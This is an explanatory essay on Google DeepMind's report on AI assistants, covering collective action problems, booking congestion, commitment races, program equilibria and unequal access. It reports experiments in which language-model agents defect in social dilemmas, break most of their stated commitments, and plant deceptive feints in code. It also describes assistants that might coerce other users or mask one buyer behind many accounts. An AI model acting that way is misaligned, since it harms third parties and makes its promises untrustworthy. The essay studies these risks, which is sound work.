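# Google DeepMind's case that AI assistants serving individual users can harm everyone together

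## What the report asks about assistants acting for many people at once

An AI assistant, as the term is used here, is software that takes a request in ordinary language and acts on it, for example by booking a table, switching a phone contract or answering an email. In April 2024 Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, published *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a 274-page report that covers subjects including privacy, emotional dependence and energy use. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) also describe a problem that nobody can see by studying one user with one assistant. They argue that even if every assistant does what its own user wants, people are not necessarily better off as a group, and in some situations everyone ends up worse off.

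The report has 57 authors, and all but five list an affiliation with Google DeepMind, Google Research or Jigsaw, another Google unit. Iason Gabriel, Arianna Manzini and Geoff Keeling led the work. Edward Hughes, Keeling, Allan Dafoe and Gabriel wrote Chapter 14, on cooperation, which contains most of the argument about combined effects. A. Stevie Bergman, Renee Shelby and Gabriel wrote Chapter 15, on people who have a poor assistant or none. The company's announcement, *The ethics of advanced AI assistants* (Gabriel and Manzini, 2024), describes the project as one of the company's largest exercises in ethical foresight. Perrigo's TIME profile, *Iason Gabriel*, reports that Gabriel expects the project to influence both how Google designs its AI systems and the rules that govern them.

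### What counts as an assistant

Gabriel and colleagues define an AI assistant as an artificial agent with a natural language interface, whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, in one or more domains and in line with the user's expectations. They use "agent" to mean anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them with a goal and some autonomy. The user sets the goal and the assistant chooses the steps. If asked for a restaurant, it might find out what food the user likes, check the calendar, search the web, offer a few options and fill in the booking form. A calculator doesn't meet the definition because it performs a fixed operation. To act in line with the user's expectations, an assistant should do more than obey instructions. It should also avoid steps that would surprise the user, or check before taking them.

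The definition is functional, so a system built for this job is still an assistant even when it does the job badly. The definition also includes no moral condition, so a system that serves its user very well but harms everyone else still qualifies. Calling a system an assistant therefore leaves open whether it benefits anyone besides its user.

In 2024 this mostly described future products. Meta's agent Muse now fits the description closely. It can phone businesses to make appointments and reservations for paying subscribers (Bell, 2026, *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf*). Meta launched Muse in Britain on 24 November 2026, and within a week Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) described restaurants struggling with automated booking requests from Muse and other software.

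### Rita, Robert and the four challenges

Most research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the right goals and values, starts from one system and the person it serves. Chapter 14 adds what it calls the cooperative AI problem, which is how to ensure that assistants aligned with individuals also have good combined effects on society. The name comes from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which proposed a field of research on helping people and machines improve their joint welfare. That paper grouped the necessary abilities into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and Chapter 14 applies all four to the example of a dinner.

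Rita and Robert plan to eat together tonight, and each has asked an assistant to find a restaurant. Rita loves Japanese food, Robert prefers Italian, and each assistant has this information about its own user. Perhaps the town has only two restaurants, one serving sushi and the other pizza. What should the assistants do?

Understanding matters because each assistant has to model the situation and the other side's wishes, some of which privacy may keep hidden. Rita, for example, might not want Robert to know what she prefers. Communication covers what to disclose, whether to try persuasion, and how to keep the two humans informed. A commitment credibly binds an assistant to a course of action, so that others must adapt to it. The faster assistant could book the sushi place a split second before the other and insist that the other agree. Or Rita's assistant could offer pizza next time, but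 Robert's would need some reason to believe the offer. A separate worry in the same chapter is whether assistants would race each other to commit. Institutions are the conventions, norms and rules the assistants can draw on, such as rolling dice or taking turns, and a further question is which of these an assistant has the authority to change.

The headings apply well beyond the case of two diners. Dafoe and colleagues had illustrated them with self-driving vehicles. A car in heavy traffic may open a gap for another that needs to cross several lanes, but only if the other commits to moving on instead of staying in front of it. A congestion charge on the same roads is an institution for all drivers.

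The dinner is an example of what game theorists call "Bach or Stravinsky". Suppose that Rita values sushi with Robert at 2, pizza with Robert at 1 and a meal alone at 0, and that Robert's values for the two restaurants are the reverse. Once they have settled on either restaurant, neither can do better by switching to the other alone, which makes both outcomes Nash equilibria. Agreement is hard to reach, and one of them will get less than they hoped for, but nobody has to enforce the agreement once they reach it.

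### Collective action problems, and what they are not

A collective action problem lacks that comfort. It is a situation in which all do best if everyone cooperates, but each gains by defecting while the others cooperate. Imagine, in a small town with few free tables, two users who want dinner on Friday and have not decided where. Assistant A and assistant B can each reserve one table, or hold three and cancel two at the last minute. With invented numbers, and A's payoff first in each cell:

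| | B holds one table | B holds three tables |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds one table** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A holds three tables** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds one table, A's user gets 3 from hoarding and 2 from restraint. If B holds three, A's user gets 1 from hoarding and 0 from restraint. Hoarding is better for A's user in both cases, and B's user has the same payoffs. So both assistants hoard, and each user gets 1 instead of the 2 they would each have gotten if both assistants had held one table.

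This is the prisoner's dilemma. In the standard notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the payoffs are ranked T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect alone, R is the reward for joint cooperation, P is the punishment for joint defection, and S is the payoff of the sole cooperator. According to the entry, each player needs to know only its own payoffs for the argument to work, so an assistant that has information only about its own user will still hoard. The entry also explains that the players need not be selfish. The same problem arises in any group whose members rationally pursue separate goals, which describes a population of loyal assistants fairly well.

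Chapter 14 uses a looser definition than the table. It requires that society does best when everyone cooperates, which the inequalities alone do not guarantee. If the sole hoarder got 5 instead of 3, the total would be higher with one hoarder (5) than with none (4). To rule that out, the reward for cooperating must be at least the average of T and S, as it is in the table. The definition also doesn't specify what an individual should do once the others have defected, so it includes some games in which the best reply to a defector is to cooperate.

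When two parties want the last table at a restaurant, one goes without, whatever their assistants do. This is simple scarcity rather than a failure to cooperate, because no pair of choices would have left both better off. Scarcity can create a collective action problem when competing for the resource wastes something. Gabriel and Manzini give the example of thousands of assistants trying to book the same service at once, which may crash the system.

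These differences affect the choice of remedy. Rita and Robert need a way to choose, such as flipping a coin. The town needs a fair way to allocate the last table, or more tables. The hoarding assistants could agree to hold one table each, but each would still gain by breaking the agreement, so something has to change the payoffs or restrain the assistants. Chapter 14's choice to open with Rita and Robert is therefore a little odd. Their dinner illustrates all four challenges, but it doesn't show loyal assistants making everyone worse off, unless the two bargain so badly that both eat alone.

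### Whom an assistant should serve

An assistant that holds three tables gives its user the choice they wanted, but Gabriel and colleagues argue in Chapter 5 that satisfying the user is not enough. They write that assistants should be "loyal but not too loyal". They describe alignment as a relationship among four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society, which includes people who have no assistant. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense. It might manipulate its user for a goal of its own, or keep the user hooked for the developer's profit. It might also restrict the user too far for a collective goal such as national security, so society's interests do not automatically come first. The failure that matters most for cooperation is an assistant letting its user dominate others or shifting burdens on to them.

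Much depends on the word "disproportionately". An assistant is meant to favour its user to some degree, and few people would call it misconduct to get its user the last table ahead of a stranger. Gabriel and colleagues would judge proportion by laws, norms and principles that emerge from a fair process of public deliberation. It is reasonable to look there, but this doesn't settle questions that no society has deliberated on, such as how many restaurant tables an assistant may hold.

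A second difficulty is how the two chapters fit together. Both users lose in the bottom right cell of the table, so neither has profited at society's expense, even though each assistant's choice favoured its own user given what the other did. Finding fault with either assistant requires considering what happens when many behave alike, and Chapter 5 mostly covers one assistant at a time. The meaning of "aligned" also shifts. The hoarding assistant is already misaligned by the four-party standard, so it would be wrong to say that fully aligned assistants cause the damage. The claim holds for user-aligned assistants, which pursue their own user's interests whatever the effect on others.

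Developers could still build that kind of assistant. Gabriel and colleagues warn that developers have a commercial incentive to make a product users like, and may neglect non-users when the harm is spread thinly over many people. Gabriel and Keeling, who led the report, kept to the wide standard in a later *Nature* article with colleagues, *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (2025). They want agents to respect the norms of society and the well-being of the user, as well as do what users and developers intend. As a starting point for oversight, they propose that an agent should do nothing that would be illegal for its user to do, though the hoarding assistant would probably pass that test.

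### One user's optimum and everyone's equilibrium

Chapter 14 ends by comparing two pictures of alignment. The first, which the chapter describes as a caricature, treats alignment with a user as constrained optimisation. The assistant maximises a quantity set by the user's goals, within limits set by society's values. Developers write these limits down, or the system learns them from human feedback. In symbols, the assistant of user *i* picks the action *a*ᵢ that maximises *U*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ) among the actions that the limits allow. The formula does not include other assistants.

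In the second picture, what user *i* gets depends on everybody's actions, *U*ᵢ(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ), and each person's decision changes everyone else's incentives. Cooperative AI is then a problem about a dynamical system, one whose state changes over time as its parts respond to one another. The main questions are where the system settles (its equilibria) and whether people are well off there. In the restaurant example, holding three tables may be the best move in the first week. As the habit spreads, restaurants start to demand deposits, and the best move changes for every user, including those who never hoarded. An assistant could solve its own optimisation problem correctly each week while the town moved towards a bad equilibrium.

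A defender of the first picture could propose that developers limit each user to one table. That would work in this case because someone has already spotted the problem and knows the remedy. But Gabriel and colleagues doubt that anyone could list such limits in advance for dilemmas where the right conduct depends on what others are doing. They ask researchers to give cooperative AI the same standing as alignment with users, while conceding that it takes more resources to study because it requires data on whole societies.

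### Foresight without experiments

Gabriel and colleagues call their method "sociotechnical speculative ethics". It is speculative because it deals with technology that often does not exist yet, and sociotechnical because it considers both the machine and the people and institutions around it. Groups of specialists drafted the chapters from existing research in fields such as computer science, economics and philosophy, and outside experts commented on them. They work this way because anyone who waits until a technology's effects are certain will probably be too late to change them.

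The researchers expect to have missed some risks, and they warn of blind spots because subject specialists did most of the writing. They describe many of their claims as empirical conjectures that experiments and the participation of affected groups could clarify. Chapter 14 cites early tests of language models in game-theoretic scenarios, but its writers ran none themselves. They doubt that small controlled experiments could capture the effects of assistants on a whole society.

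The lack of experiments weakens some parts of the argument more than others. With payoffs like those in the table, it follows by arithmetic that loyal assistants will hoard and that this will leave their users worse off. But in April 2024 there was very little evidence on whether assistants on the market face such payoffs, how often they do, or whether they then defect.

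## Collective action problems, congestion and feedback loops

In Chapter 14, Hughes and colleagues do not number the steps of their argument about collective action problems such as the hoarding of restaurant tables. Set out as premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Many situations in ordinary life reward defection.
2. In such a situation, an assistant that pursues only its own user's interests will find defection rational.
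3. Assistants put a powerful means of pursuing self-interest into the hands of a great many users.
4. The social norms and concern for reputation that usually restrain people do not necessarily restrain assistants.
5. So as user-aligned assistants spread, people as a group end up worse off.

Hughes and colleagues conclude cautiously that such assistants have "the potential to exacerbate these problems". "Exacerbate" implies a comparison with how people behave now, when they book tables and buy tickets themselves, and they don't behave especially well. None of the experiments below ran the same games with people, so they can show that agents do badly, but not that agents do worse than their users would have.

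### Dilemmas that a law can settle

Individuals often gain by defecting in a social dilemma. Hughes and colleagues separate the dilemmas that a law can settle from those that it can't. The law settles whether to pay for an item in a shop, for example, so developers can build that rule into an assistant. But a regulator would have to impose the rule, or developers would have to agree on it, with penalties for breaking it. Without penalties, developers would face their own collective action problem, because any company could gain an advantage by letting its assistant cheat for customers.

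Other dilemmas have no such answer, such as how far one country should cut its use of polluting energy, or whether someone should buy a ticket for neighbourhood fireworks they can see from the street. An assistant can truthfully tell its user that a ticket isn't necessary, but if every household gets that advice, there may be no fireworks next year.

Businesses can also set their own rules, which fall between laws and norms. A restaurant can limit bookings to one per phone number without relying on a law or on customers' good manners. This matters a good deal for the congestion claim, because many of the tasks people give to assistants go through a website or app whose owner can change the incentives.

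### Whether a loyal assistant defects

In a single round of the hoarding game, a loyal assistant should hoard. When the game repeats, someone who will depend on the same people or resource again may do better by cooperating. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied repeated dilemmas in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, using three of the cheaper current language models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini.

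In the public goods game, each player keeps one unit or contributes it. Contributions double in value, and all players split the total equally. With *n* players, a contributor gives up 1 and gets back 2/*n* from that contribution, which is 0.5 in a group of four and about 0.03 in a group of 64. Each player ends up with 2 if everyone contributes and 1 if no one does. In the collective risk game, the group avoids a disaster only if at least half its members contribute. In the common pool game, players harvest a stock that regrows if they limit what they take. If everyone harvests as much as possible in the first round, they destroy the stock permanently.

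The researchers asked each model to write a strategy in plain words instead of choosing move by move. The prompt called for either a Collective attitude ("altruistic", "prosocial") or a Selfish one ("opportunistic", "self-interested"). The same model then turned the strategy into code. This produced 9,216 strategies that could play one another in groups of up to 256. The researchers also ran the public goods strategies against every possible sequence of opponents' moves in a small group. Depending on the model, the Selfish strategies contributed 8% to 14% of the time and the Collective ones 39% to 68%.

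Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users to see which attitude would spread. Each user had a model and an attitude, and tended to copy users with higher earnings. The table gives averages from the end of 100 runs of 2,000 generations each. Welfare is the total reward on a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%).

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
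|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

The researchers think small groups probably did better because chance sometimes puts four cooperators together, and they earn enough for others to copy them. With 64 players this hardly ever happens. Of the experiments so far, this one most strongly supports the argument's conclusion. The simulated users just copied what worked, yet in large public goods games they ended up close to the worst possible result.

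The experiment's design favours that result, however. Players are anonymous and can't communicate, so reputation can't influence them. Willis and colleagues therefore assume, rather than test, that norms fail to restrain assistants. They also left out brand loyalty and the cost of switching, and they present the results as a sign of risks rather than a forecast. Few people tell an assistant to be selfish when they ask it to book a table, and the experiment doesn't cover prompts that mention no attitude.

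*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) gave models a more ordinary instruction, which was to keep their own electricity supply going. In each of 180 runs, four copies of one model shared an energy reserve that partly refilled itself. When renewable supply could cover demand, the groups kept the reserve healthy. When demand was 20% above the reserve's maximum refill rate, the groups nearly emptied it within 24 rounds in 29 of the 30 runs at the standard setting.

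The researchers then calculated what purely self-interested players would do. Players who valued each round at 95% of the one before would have preserved the reserve, while players who valued it at 90% would have drained it. The agents drew too much power early and left themselves short later, which was poor service even by their own instructions, so excessive loyalty alone doesn't explain their behavior. Extra reasoning effort helped the Gemini model a great deal, but not the GPT or Grok models. The setting is artificial, with no communication and no mixing of models, but it suggests that assistants may defect even where defection is a mistake.

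### Ticket bots and the restraints on people

Hughes and colleagues cite ticket bots as evidence that the problem is real. The bots buy tickets in bulk to resell at a profit, which undermines fair pricing. They also illustrate how automation can weaken social restraint. Keiwan Wind, an assistant professor of information systems interviewed in *The AI in the line* (Isaacs, 2026), points out that a person holding 200 places in a physical queue for a reseller would attract attention at once, whereas someone doing the same through online accounts can go unnoticed.

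The example is a poor fit for a collective action problem, though, because the resellers win and the fans lose. It would fit better if every fan had a bot. According to Wind, that could happen as some people gain an edge from AI agents, others adopt them to keep up, and an agent eventually becomes almost a requirement. Canada's Globe and Mail newspaper tried an AI bot and found it remarkably easy to get a high-demand booking as soon as it became available. Building such a bot once took considerable programming skill, so the claim that assistants give many people a powerful new way to pursue their own interests looks sound.

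The claim about reputation is weaker. A user may be anonymous to a restaurant or an airline, but a few large developers serve millions of users, and a business can block a developer's agents. United Airlines is restricting AI agents from booking flights, though its reasons were security and possible breaches of federal transport and aviation rules, not overload (Campbell, *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*, 2026). Still, a developer whose assistants caused trouble for businesses would risk losing access for all its users, which is a stronger sanction than most rude customers face.

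### A thousand users and a hundred tables

The congestion claim is that many assistants seeking the same limited service at once will overload it or cause waste. The example of thousands of assistants crashing a booking system comes from the company's announcement, where Gabriel and colleagues use it to illustrate a collective action problem. They are vaguer in the full report. In Chapter 20, they remark only that two or more assistants might try to use the same tools or services. In Chapter 14, they describe traffic congestion as a problem assistants could relieve if users volunteered information that helped to route vehicles. The closest example of overload in that chapter is "thrashing", in which computer processes compete for memory and the constant swapping slows the work that would end the competition.

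An illustrative example with invented numbers shows what the claim needs. Suppose 1,000 users each want one of 100 tables, and the booking system draws 100 requests at random. If every assistant sends one request, each user has a 10% chance. Now one assistant sends ten. There are 1,009 requests, and its user's chance of getting at least one table is

1 − (909/1009 × 908/1008 × … × 900/1000) ≈ 65%.

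Everyone else's chance falls from 10% to 9.9%, which nobody would notice. If all the assistants send ten requests, traffic rises tenfold to 10,000 requests, and each user's chance returns to about 10% (strictly 9.6%, since a few users win two tables). Anyone who goes back to a single request now has a 1% chance. Assistants also have a reason to send more than ten, because one that sent 100 while the others sent ten would give its user a chance of about 63%.

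Users have the incentives of a prisoner's dilemma, but they lose only 0.4 of a percentage point when everyone moves from one request to ten. Nearly all the harm comes from the traffic. Either somebody pays for extra servers to handle it, or the system crashes and nobody gets a table until it is running again.

A restaurant could remove the dilemma by accepting one request per user. Everyone would have a 10% chance again, however selfish the assistants were. This objection succeeds for a single service that can reliably tell its users apart, because the harm came from a rule that rewarded repeat requests, and the service can change that rule. The objection is weaker where identities are easy to fake. Wind warns that agents may spread their transactions over many accounts, so that one buyer looks like hundreds. A limit at one restaurant also doesn't stop an assistant from holding tables at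 five different restaurants. And if the restaurant serves whoever comes first, assistants will compete on speed, and a thousand single requests may arrive in the same second.

### Overload without defection

Assistants that make similar predictions can also crowd a service without any of them sending extra requests. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven agents decide, over 500 rounds, whether to try for a resource with room for one to six of them. An agent gained a point if it tried when there was room or held back when there wasn't, and otherwise lost a point. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, neither choice is always better, and the agents need to avoid all making the same one.

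When the resource had room for fewer than about half the agents, groups that combined different models with learning overloaded it more often than agents that flipped weighted coins. With more room, these groups did better and overload fell almost to zero. In the most elaborate version, where agents also formed factions, a resource with one place was overloaded 91.5% of the time. Seven coin-flippers who each try with a probability of one in seven would overload it about 26% of the time.

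This is weak evidence about current assistants. Johnson used GPT-2 and other old models with 124 to 410 million parameters, tiny by today's standards. Each model predicted the next digit in a list of recent demand figures, without any description of the situation, and separate code turned the prediction into a choice. Johnson defends the small models as realistic for devices that run without an internet connection, which may be right for a car or a medical pump but not for an assistant that books restaurants. The coin-flippers also had an unfair advantage because Johnson set their odds using the true capacity, which the other agents never learned.

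Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, played a similar game with larger commercial models, in groups of three or four that did know the capacity. The bigger models overloaded the resource 72.5% of the time and the smaller ones 53.8%, although the researchers concede that they did not fully control the comparison. With three agents and one place, flipping coins would have overloaded it 25.9% of the time. Mori and Johnson explain the result by arguing that agents reasoning in similar ways from the same recent history tend to make the same choice. If that carries over to assistants, limiting each user to one request would be a weaker remedy, because a thousand assistants running on the same model could all send their single request to the same restaurant.

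### Runaway processes

Hughes and colleagues also worry about runaway processes, which speed themselves up through feedback between interacting agents. Their main example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. US share indices began to fall at 2.32pm, and by 2.47pm a trillion dollars of market value had disappeared. Many experts blame automated trading. In unusual market conditions, selling set off more selling, until an automatic pause in trading broke the cycle. Twenty minutes later the indices had regained most of the loss. The episode is relevant to loyal assistants because a program that sells into a falling market may be serving its owner well. The booking race has a similar loop, where extra requests reduce the value of each request, which gives every assistant a reason to send more.

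More worryingly, Hughes and colleagues cite research suggesting that a small change in conditions may tip a society into defection, and that only a larger change in the opposite direction will restore cooperation, an effect called hysteresis. Suppose most residents buy a fireworks ticket because their neighbours do. The price rises from $5 to $6 and a few people stop paying. Others notice and stop too, until hardly anyone pays. Cutting the price back to $5 may not bring buyers back, because their neighbours are no longer buying.

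Lost cooperation is hard to regain when defection becomes more attractive as others take it up, but not every dilemma works this way. In the booking example, defection becomes less attractive. If a table is worth $50 to each user, a second request is worth about $4.50 when everyone else sends one, and about 50 cents when everyone else sends ten. A $5 charge for each extra request would therefore remove the incentive to send more, however many others were sending. The flash crash doesn't illustrate the trap either, because prices recovered quickly. Hughes and colleagues also mention social media, where posts that go viral tend to be negative. That is evidence of rapid spread, but not that the spread is harder to reverse.

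### Services under strain in 2025 and 2026

Restaurants have already struggled with automated booking requests, but job applications fit the argument more closely. AI makes an extra application easy to send, which may help the applicant, but employers have to deal with all of them. LinkedIn's chief executive, quoted by Burleigh in *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications* (2026), says job seekers send 30% more applications than before the pandemic. Walker (2026), in *The job application got faster. The job search got worse*, reports that hiring takes longer even as applying gets quicker.

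The company Employment Hero found that 44% of New Zealand's workforce had experienced "ghosting", or silence from the other side, during a job search. Edmunds (2026), in *Applicants 'ghosted' as AI floods job market*, reports the company's view that this happens partly because the number of applicants sometimes overwhelms employers. One employer can't solve this by limiting each person to a single application, because candidates apply to many employers.

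The evidence is inconclusive, though. Employment Hero sells recruitment software, and its figure doesn't show that ghosting has increased. A 30% rise since before the pandemic could have several causes, including a weak job market. People may also be using AI to write applications that they then send themselves, rather than handing the whole task to an assistant.

There is even less evidence about bookings. British Columbia's parks agency has tightened its day-use reservation system against bots, as Marsh reports in *BC Parks updates day-use reservation system to prevent bots* (2026), but these bots may not be AI assistants. Wind says there is no good evidence yet of how widely people use AI agents for reservations. The cybersecurity firm Human Security found that AI-driven internet traffic nearly tripled in 2025, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026). Traffic from agents and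 AI-operated browsers grew very fast but remained a tiny share of the total.

Willis and colleagues mention small code-hosting sites that went offline under the load from crawlers, programs that download web pages in bulk. Those crawlers were gathering training data for AI models, not carrying out tasks for individual users.

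## Gains for some users at others' expense: commitment races and unequal access

All users lose when every assistant hoards restaurant tables, but with some of the other risks in Google DeepMind's report, some users gain at others' expense. An assistant may get its user a better outcome by forcing someone else to adapt, or by being more capable than the assistant on the other side of a deal.

### The race to commit first

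Hughes and colleagues warn of an "arms race" in the commitments that assistants can make and carry out. Companies will offer many versions of assistants, and those with more credible commitments are more likely to get their way. The researchers predict that, from the users' point of view, the most successful assistants will be those that "commit the fastest and the hardest".

They illustrate this with the game of chicken. Two drivers head straight for each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but if neither does, they crash. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the car where the other can see it, that driver can no longer swerve, so the other has to. The trick only works for whoever does it first, and if both throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, they crash. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the same danger for any agents that choose actions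 purely for their expected consequences. Such agents want to commit as early as possible, but committing too soon can be disastrous.

Suppose Rita and Robert each value their favourite restaurant at 3, the other's favourite at 2 and a failed evening at 0. If their assistants take turns choosing, each user gets 2.5 on average. Suppose instead that each assistant rushes to book a non-refundable table at its own user's favourite. With probability *q*, both bookings go through and the evening fails. Otherwise only one booking goes through, and it is equally likely to be Rita's or Robert's. Each user's expected value is then 2.5(1 − *q*), which is 2.0 when *q* is 0.2.

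A loyal assistant will race if *q* is below 0.2, because racing then gets its user more whatever the other assistant does. Against a patient assistant, racing gets 3 instead of 2.5. Against another racer, racing gets 2.5(1 − *q*) and giving way gets 2. The race is then a prisoner's dilemma. With *q* at 0.1, for example, both assistants race and each user gets 2.25, instead of the 2.5 each would get if both assistants were patient.

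If *q* is above 0.2, the game becomes chicken, because an assistant does best to yield when the other is certain to race. One assistant may then race every week, for a payoff of 3, while the other yields, for a payoff of 2. The total is 5, the same as if they took turns, but the yielding assistant's user always gets the worse restaurant.

### From commitment to coercion

If Rita's assistant has paid for a table at the sushi place, Robert can only eat sushi or eat alone, unless he bypasses the assistants altogether. Hughes and colleagues call this coercion in the sense that his options have narrowed. Over time he may come to trust Rita less, without either of them realising that an assistant is the cause.

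"Coercion" is a strong word for a booking that leaves Robert with his second-favourite meal, and Hughes and colleagues accept that the harm between friends may be small. But they would have serious misgivings if Rita and Robert were elected representatives dividing public money between education and social care, especially if the two left the details to their assistants. One reason to agree, which they do not spell out, is that the harm would fall on schoolchildren and people who need care, who, unlike Robert, have no part in the negotiation. Hughes and colleagues do not consider commitment bad in itself. A company that uses AI to bring a product to market first gains an advantage over its rivals, and the public may benefit too.

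A commitment only has this power if the other side believes it, and so far AI agents' promises are not very reliable. *When Agents Lie* (2026) reports how often language models broke their commitments over ten rounds in various games. In a tragedy of the commons, where players can ruin a shared resource by overusing it, a Llama model broke 10% of its commitments, a Claude model 54% and a GPT model 74%. In the El Farol game, where players decide whether to visit a bar that may be overcrowded, the Llama model broke 99%. A model's reliability in one game is evidently a poor guide to its reliability in another. An assistant therefore needs something firmer than a promise, such as a deposit, whether it wants to force Robert to give in or to cooperate by offering him pizza next time.

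### Programs that read each other

Hughes and colleagues also see an opportunity here, because software can make commitments that others can verify. They cite an idea from Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) that works in the hoarding game. In that game, each user gets 2 if both assistants hold one table and 1 if both hold three. If one assistant holds three tables and the other holds one, the hoarder's user gets 3 and the other user gets 0.

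1. Instead of choosing directly, each assistant submits a short program that will make the choice.
2. Each program can read the other's text.
3. Both assistants submit the same program: if the other program is identical to this one, hold one table; otherwise, hold three.
4. The texts match, so both programs hold one table and each user gets 2.
5. If assistant A submits any other program, the texts don't match and B's program holds three. A's user then gets 1 at most.

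Neither assistant can gain by changing its program, even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. The method works without reputation or later punishment.

Tennenholtz proves more generally that, in any game, programs of this kind can sustain any outcome the players' strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least as much as they could secure if all the others tried to minimise their payoff. In the table game, that minimum is 1. This result also allows very unequal bargains. Suppose the matching programs make B always hold one table, while A holds one 60% of the time and three otherwise. A's user averages 2.4 and B's user 1.2. B still has no reason to deviate, because A's program would respond by hoarding, leaving B's user with at most 1. Assistants could therefore race to propose the program that favours their own user.

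A practical problem is also that one extra space in either text would make both programs hoard. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* calls Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" and proposes programs that run each other instead, so that two programs that behave alike get the same treatment. Analysing an opponent's code also used to be difficult. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), it was so unreliable in an early prisoner's dilemma tournament that the top finishers ignored the other programs' code.

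Language models have made this easier. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 84% of the time even when the researchers scrambled every name in the code. They also had agents write programs to play against each other over several rounds, letting each agent see its opponent's previous program each time. Agents told to deceive put feints into their code but didn't score much better than their opponents.

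An assistant's own decisions come from a large neural network, which its developer may want to keep secret. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical. A short program written for one booking would avoid this difficulty if the other side could check that only this program made the booking.

### No assistant, a worse one or a harmful one

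So far both users have had an assistant of similar quality. In Chapter 15, Bergman and colleagues use the term "differential access" for three other situations. In one, some people have a good assistant and others have none, perhaps because they can't pay or don't belong to the right institution. For example, an assistant might help its users write better college application essays, while other applicants write theirs without one.

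Unequal access can also mean having an inferior version of an assistant. Some people may have a slow connection, a free tier with fewer features, or an assistant that often fails to recognize what they say because of their accent. Bergman and colleagues cite research on voice assistants in which speakers of African-American Vernacular English changed how they talked in order to be understood. This adaptation also makes the fault harder for developers to detect.

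The worst situation is having to depend on an assistant that does harm. Police officers might arrest the wrong person because their assistant is bad at telling Black people apart, even though that person never chose to use it. Some of these failures are hard to see. For example, a rejected job applicant may never find out whether a faulty assistant caused the rejection.

People who use AI assistants sometimes gain at the expense of people without one. College places are limited, so when assistants help some applicants write better essays, the other applicants' chances fall. But an assistant that helps people claim a government benefit saves its users time at no one else's expense, as long as others can still reach the office by phone. Bergman and colleagues worry that if hospitals or phone companies come to deal with people mainly through assistants, opting out may no longer be realistic.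 They also recognise that people without access can benefit, for instance when researchers use an assistant to make a medical discovery.

Gabriel returned to the subject in a later paper with Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025). *Agentic Inequality* considers how many agents a person can use, as well as the agents' availability and quality. Someone who could afford ten assistants, each with its own account, could enter a booking lottery ten times even if the restaurant allowed only one request per account. Sharp and colleagues argue that agents differ from earlier technologies because people can delegate work to them on a large scale and one person's agents can compete directly with another's.

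### Easier meetings and new in-groups

Hughes and colleagues suggest that assistants could also divide people socially. If users find it easier to schedule meetings with each other than with non-users, they may start to favour other users. People already tend to favour those who resemble them, and convenience could strengthen that tendency and reduce trust and fairness between users and non-users. The telephone gave its owners a similar advantage, but assistants could also help their users with groceries, job applications and rent negotiations.

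In a bargaining experiment, the people who seemed to be represented by AI did worse. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, put people in groups of three to divide 12 points. Any two players could make a deal and leave out the third. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, although people made every decision. In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18% less, mostly because they got worse terms in the deals they joined. The penalty was about the same when the instructions described the AI as acting for a human.

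For now, then, a user who sends an assistant may lose some goodwill. But the experiment can't show whether users would favour one another, because the players didn't know their own labels. It also didn't test the convenience that is supposed to bring users together.

### Whether assistants will spread like search engines

Hughes and colleagues are nonetheless hopeful about access, because information is non-rival, meaning one person's use leaves just as much for others, and is hard to keep from people. Billionaires and people on median wages typically use the same search engines and social media. Assistants may spread in the same way, especially since using them takes little specialist knowledge.

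The comparison fits the underlying model better than the service. Copying a trained model costs very little, but every task an assistant does uses computing time, and complex tasks use more. Developers can also easily exclude people who don't pay, as Meta does with Muse's phone calls. Sharp and colleagues expect companies to attract users with cheap basic agents and charge more for better planning, greater reliability, more tools or large numbers of agents. They predict broad access to basic systems but continued inequality in the most valuable uses.

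A basic assistant may be good enough for most errands, particularly if computing keeps getting cheaper. It could help a tenant fill in a form as well as an expensive one could. But if the tenant is negotiating the rent, the outcome depends on how their assistant compares with the landlord's.

### Stronger and weaker agents in negotiation

The most realistic evidence on this comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which agents traded real belongings. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees each received a $100 budget and an agent that bought and sold for them without asking for approval. The researchers ran four versions of the market with the same people and goods. In two of them, they randomly assigned each person's agent to run on either Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

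For the same item, Opus agents got $2.68 more on average than Haiku agents as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers, in a market where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

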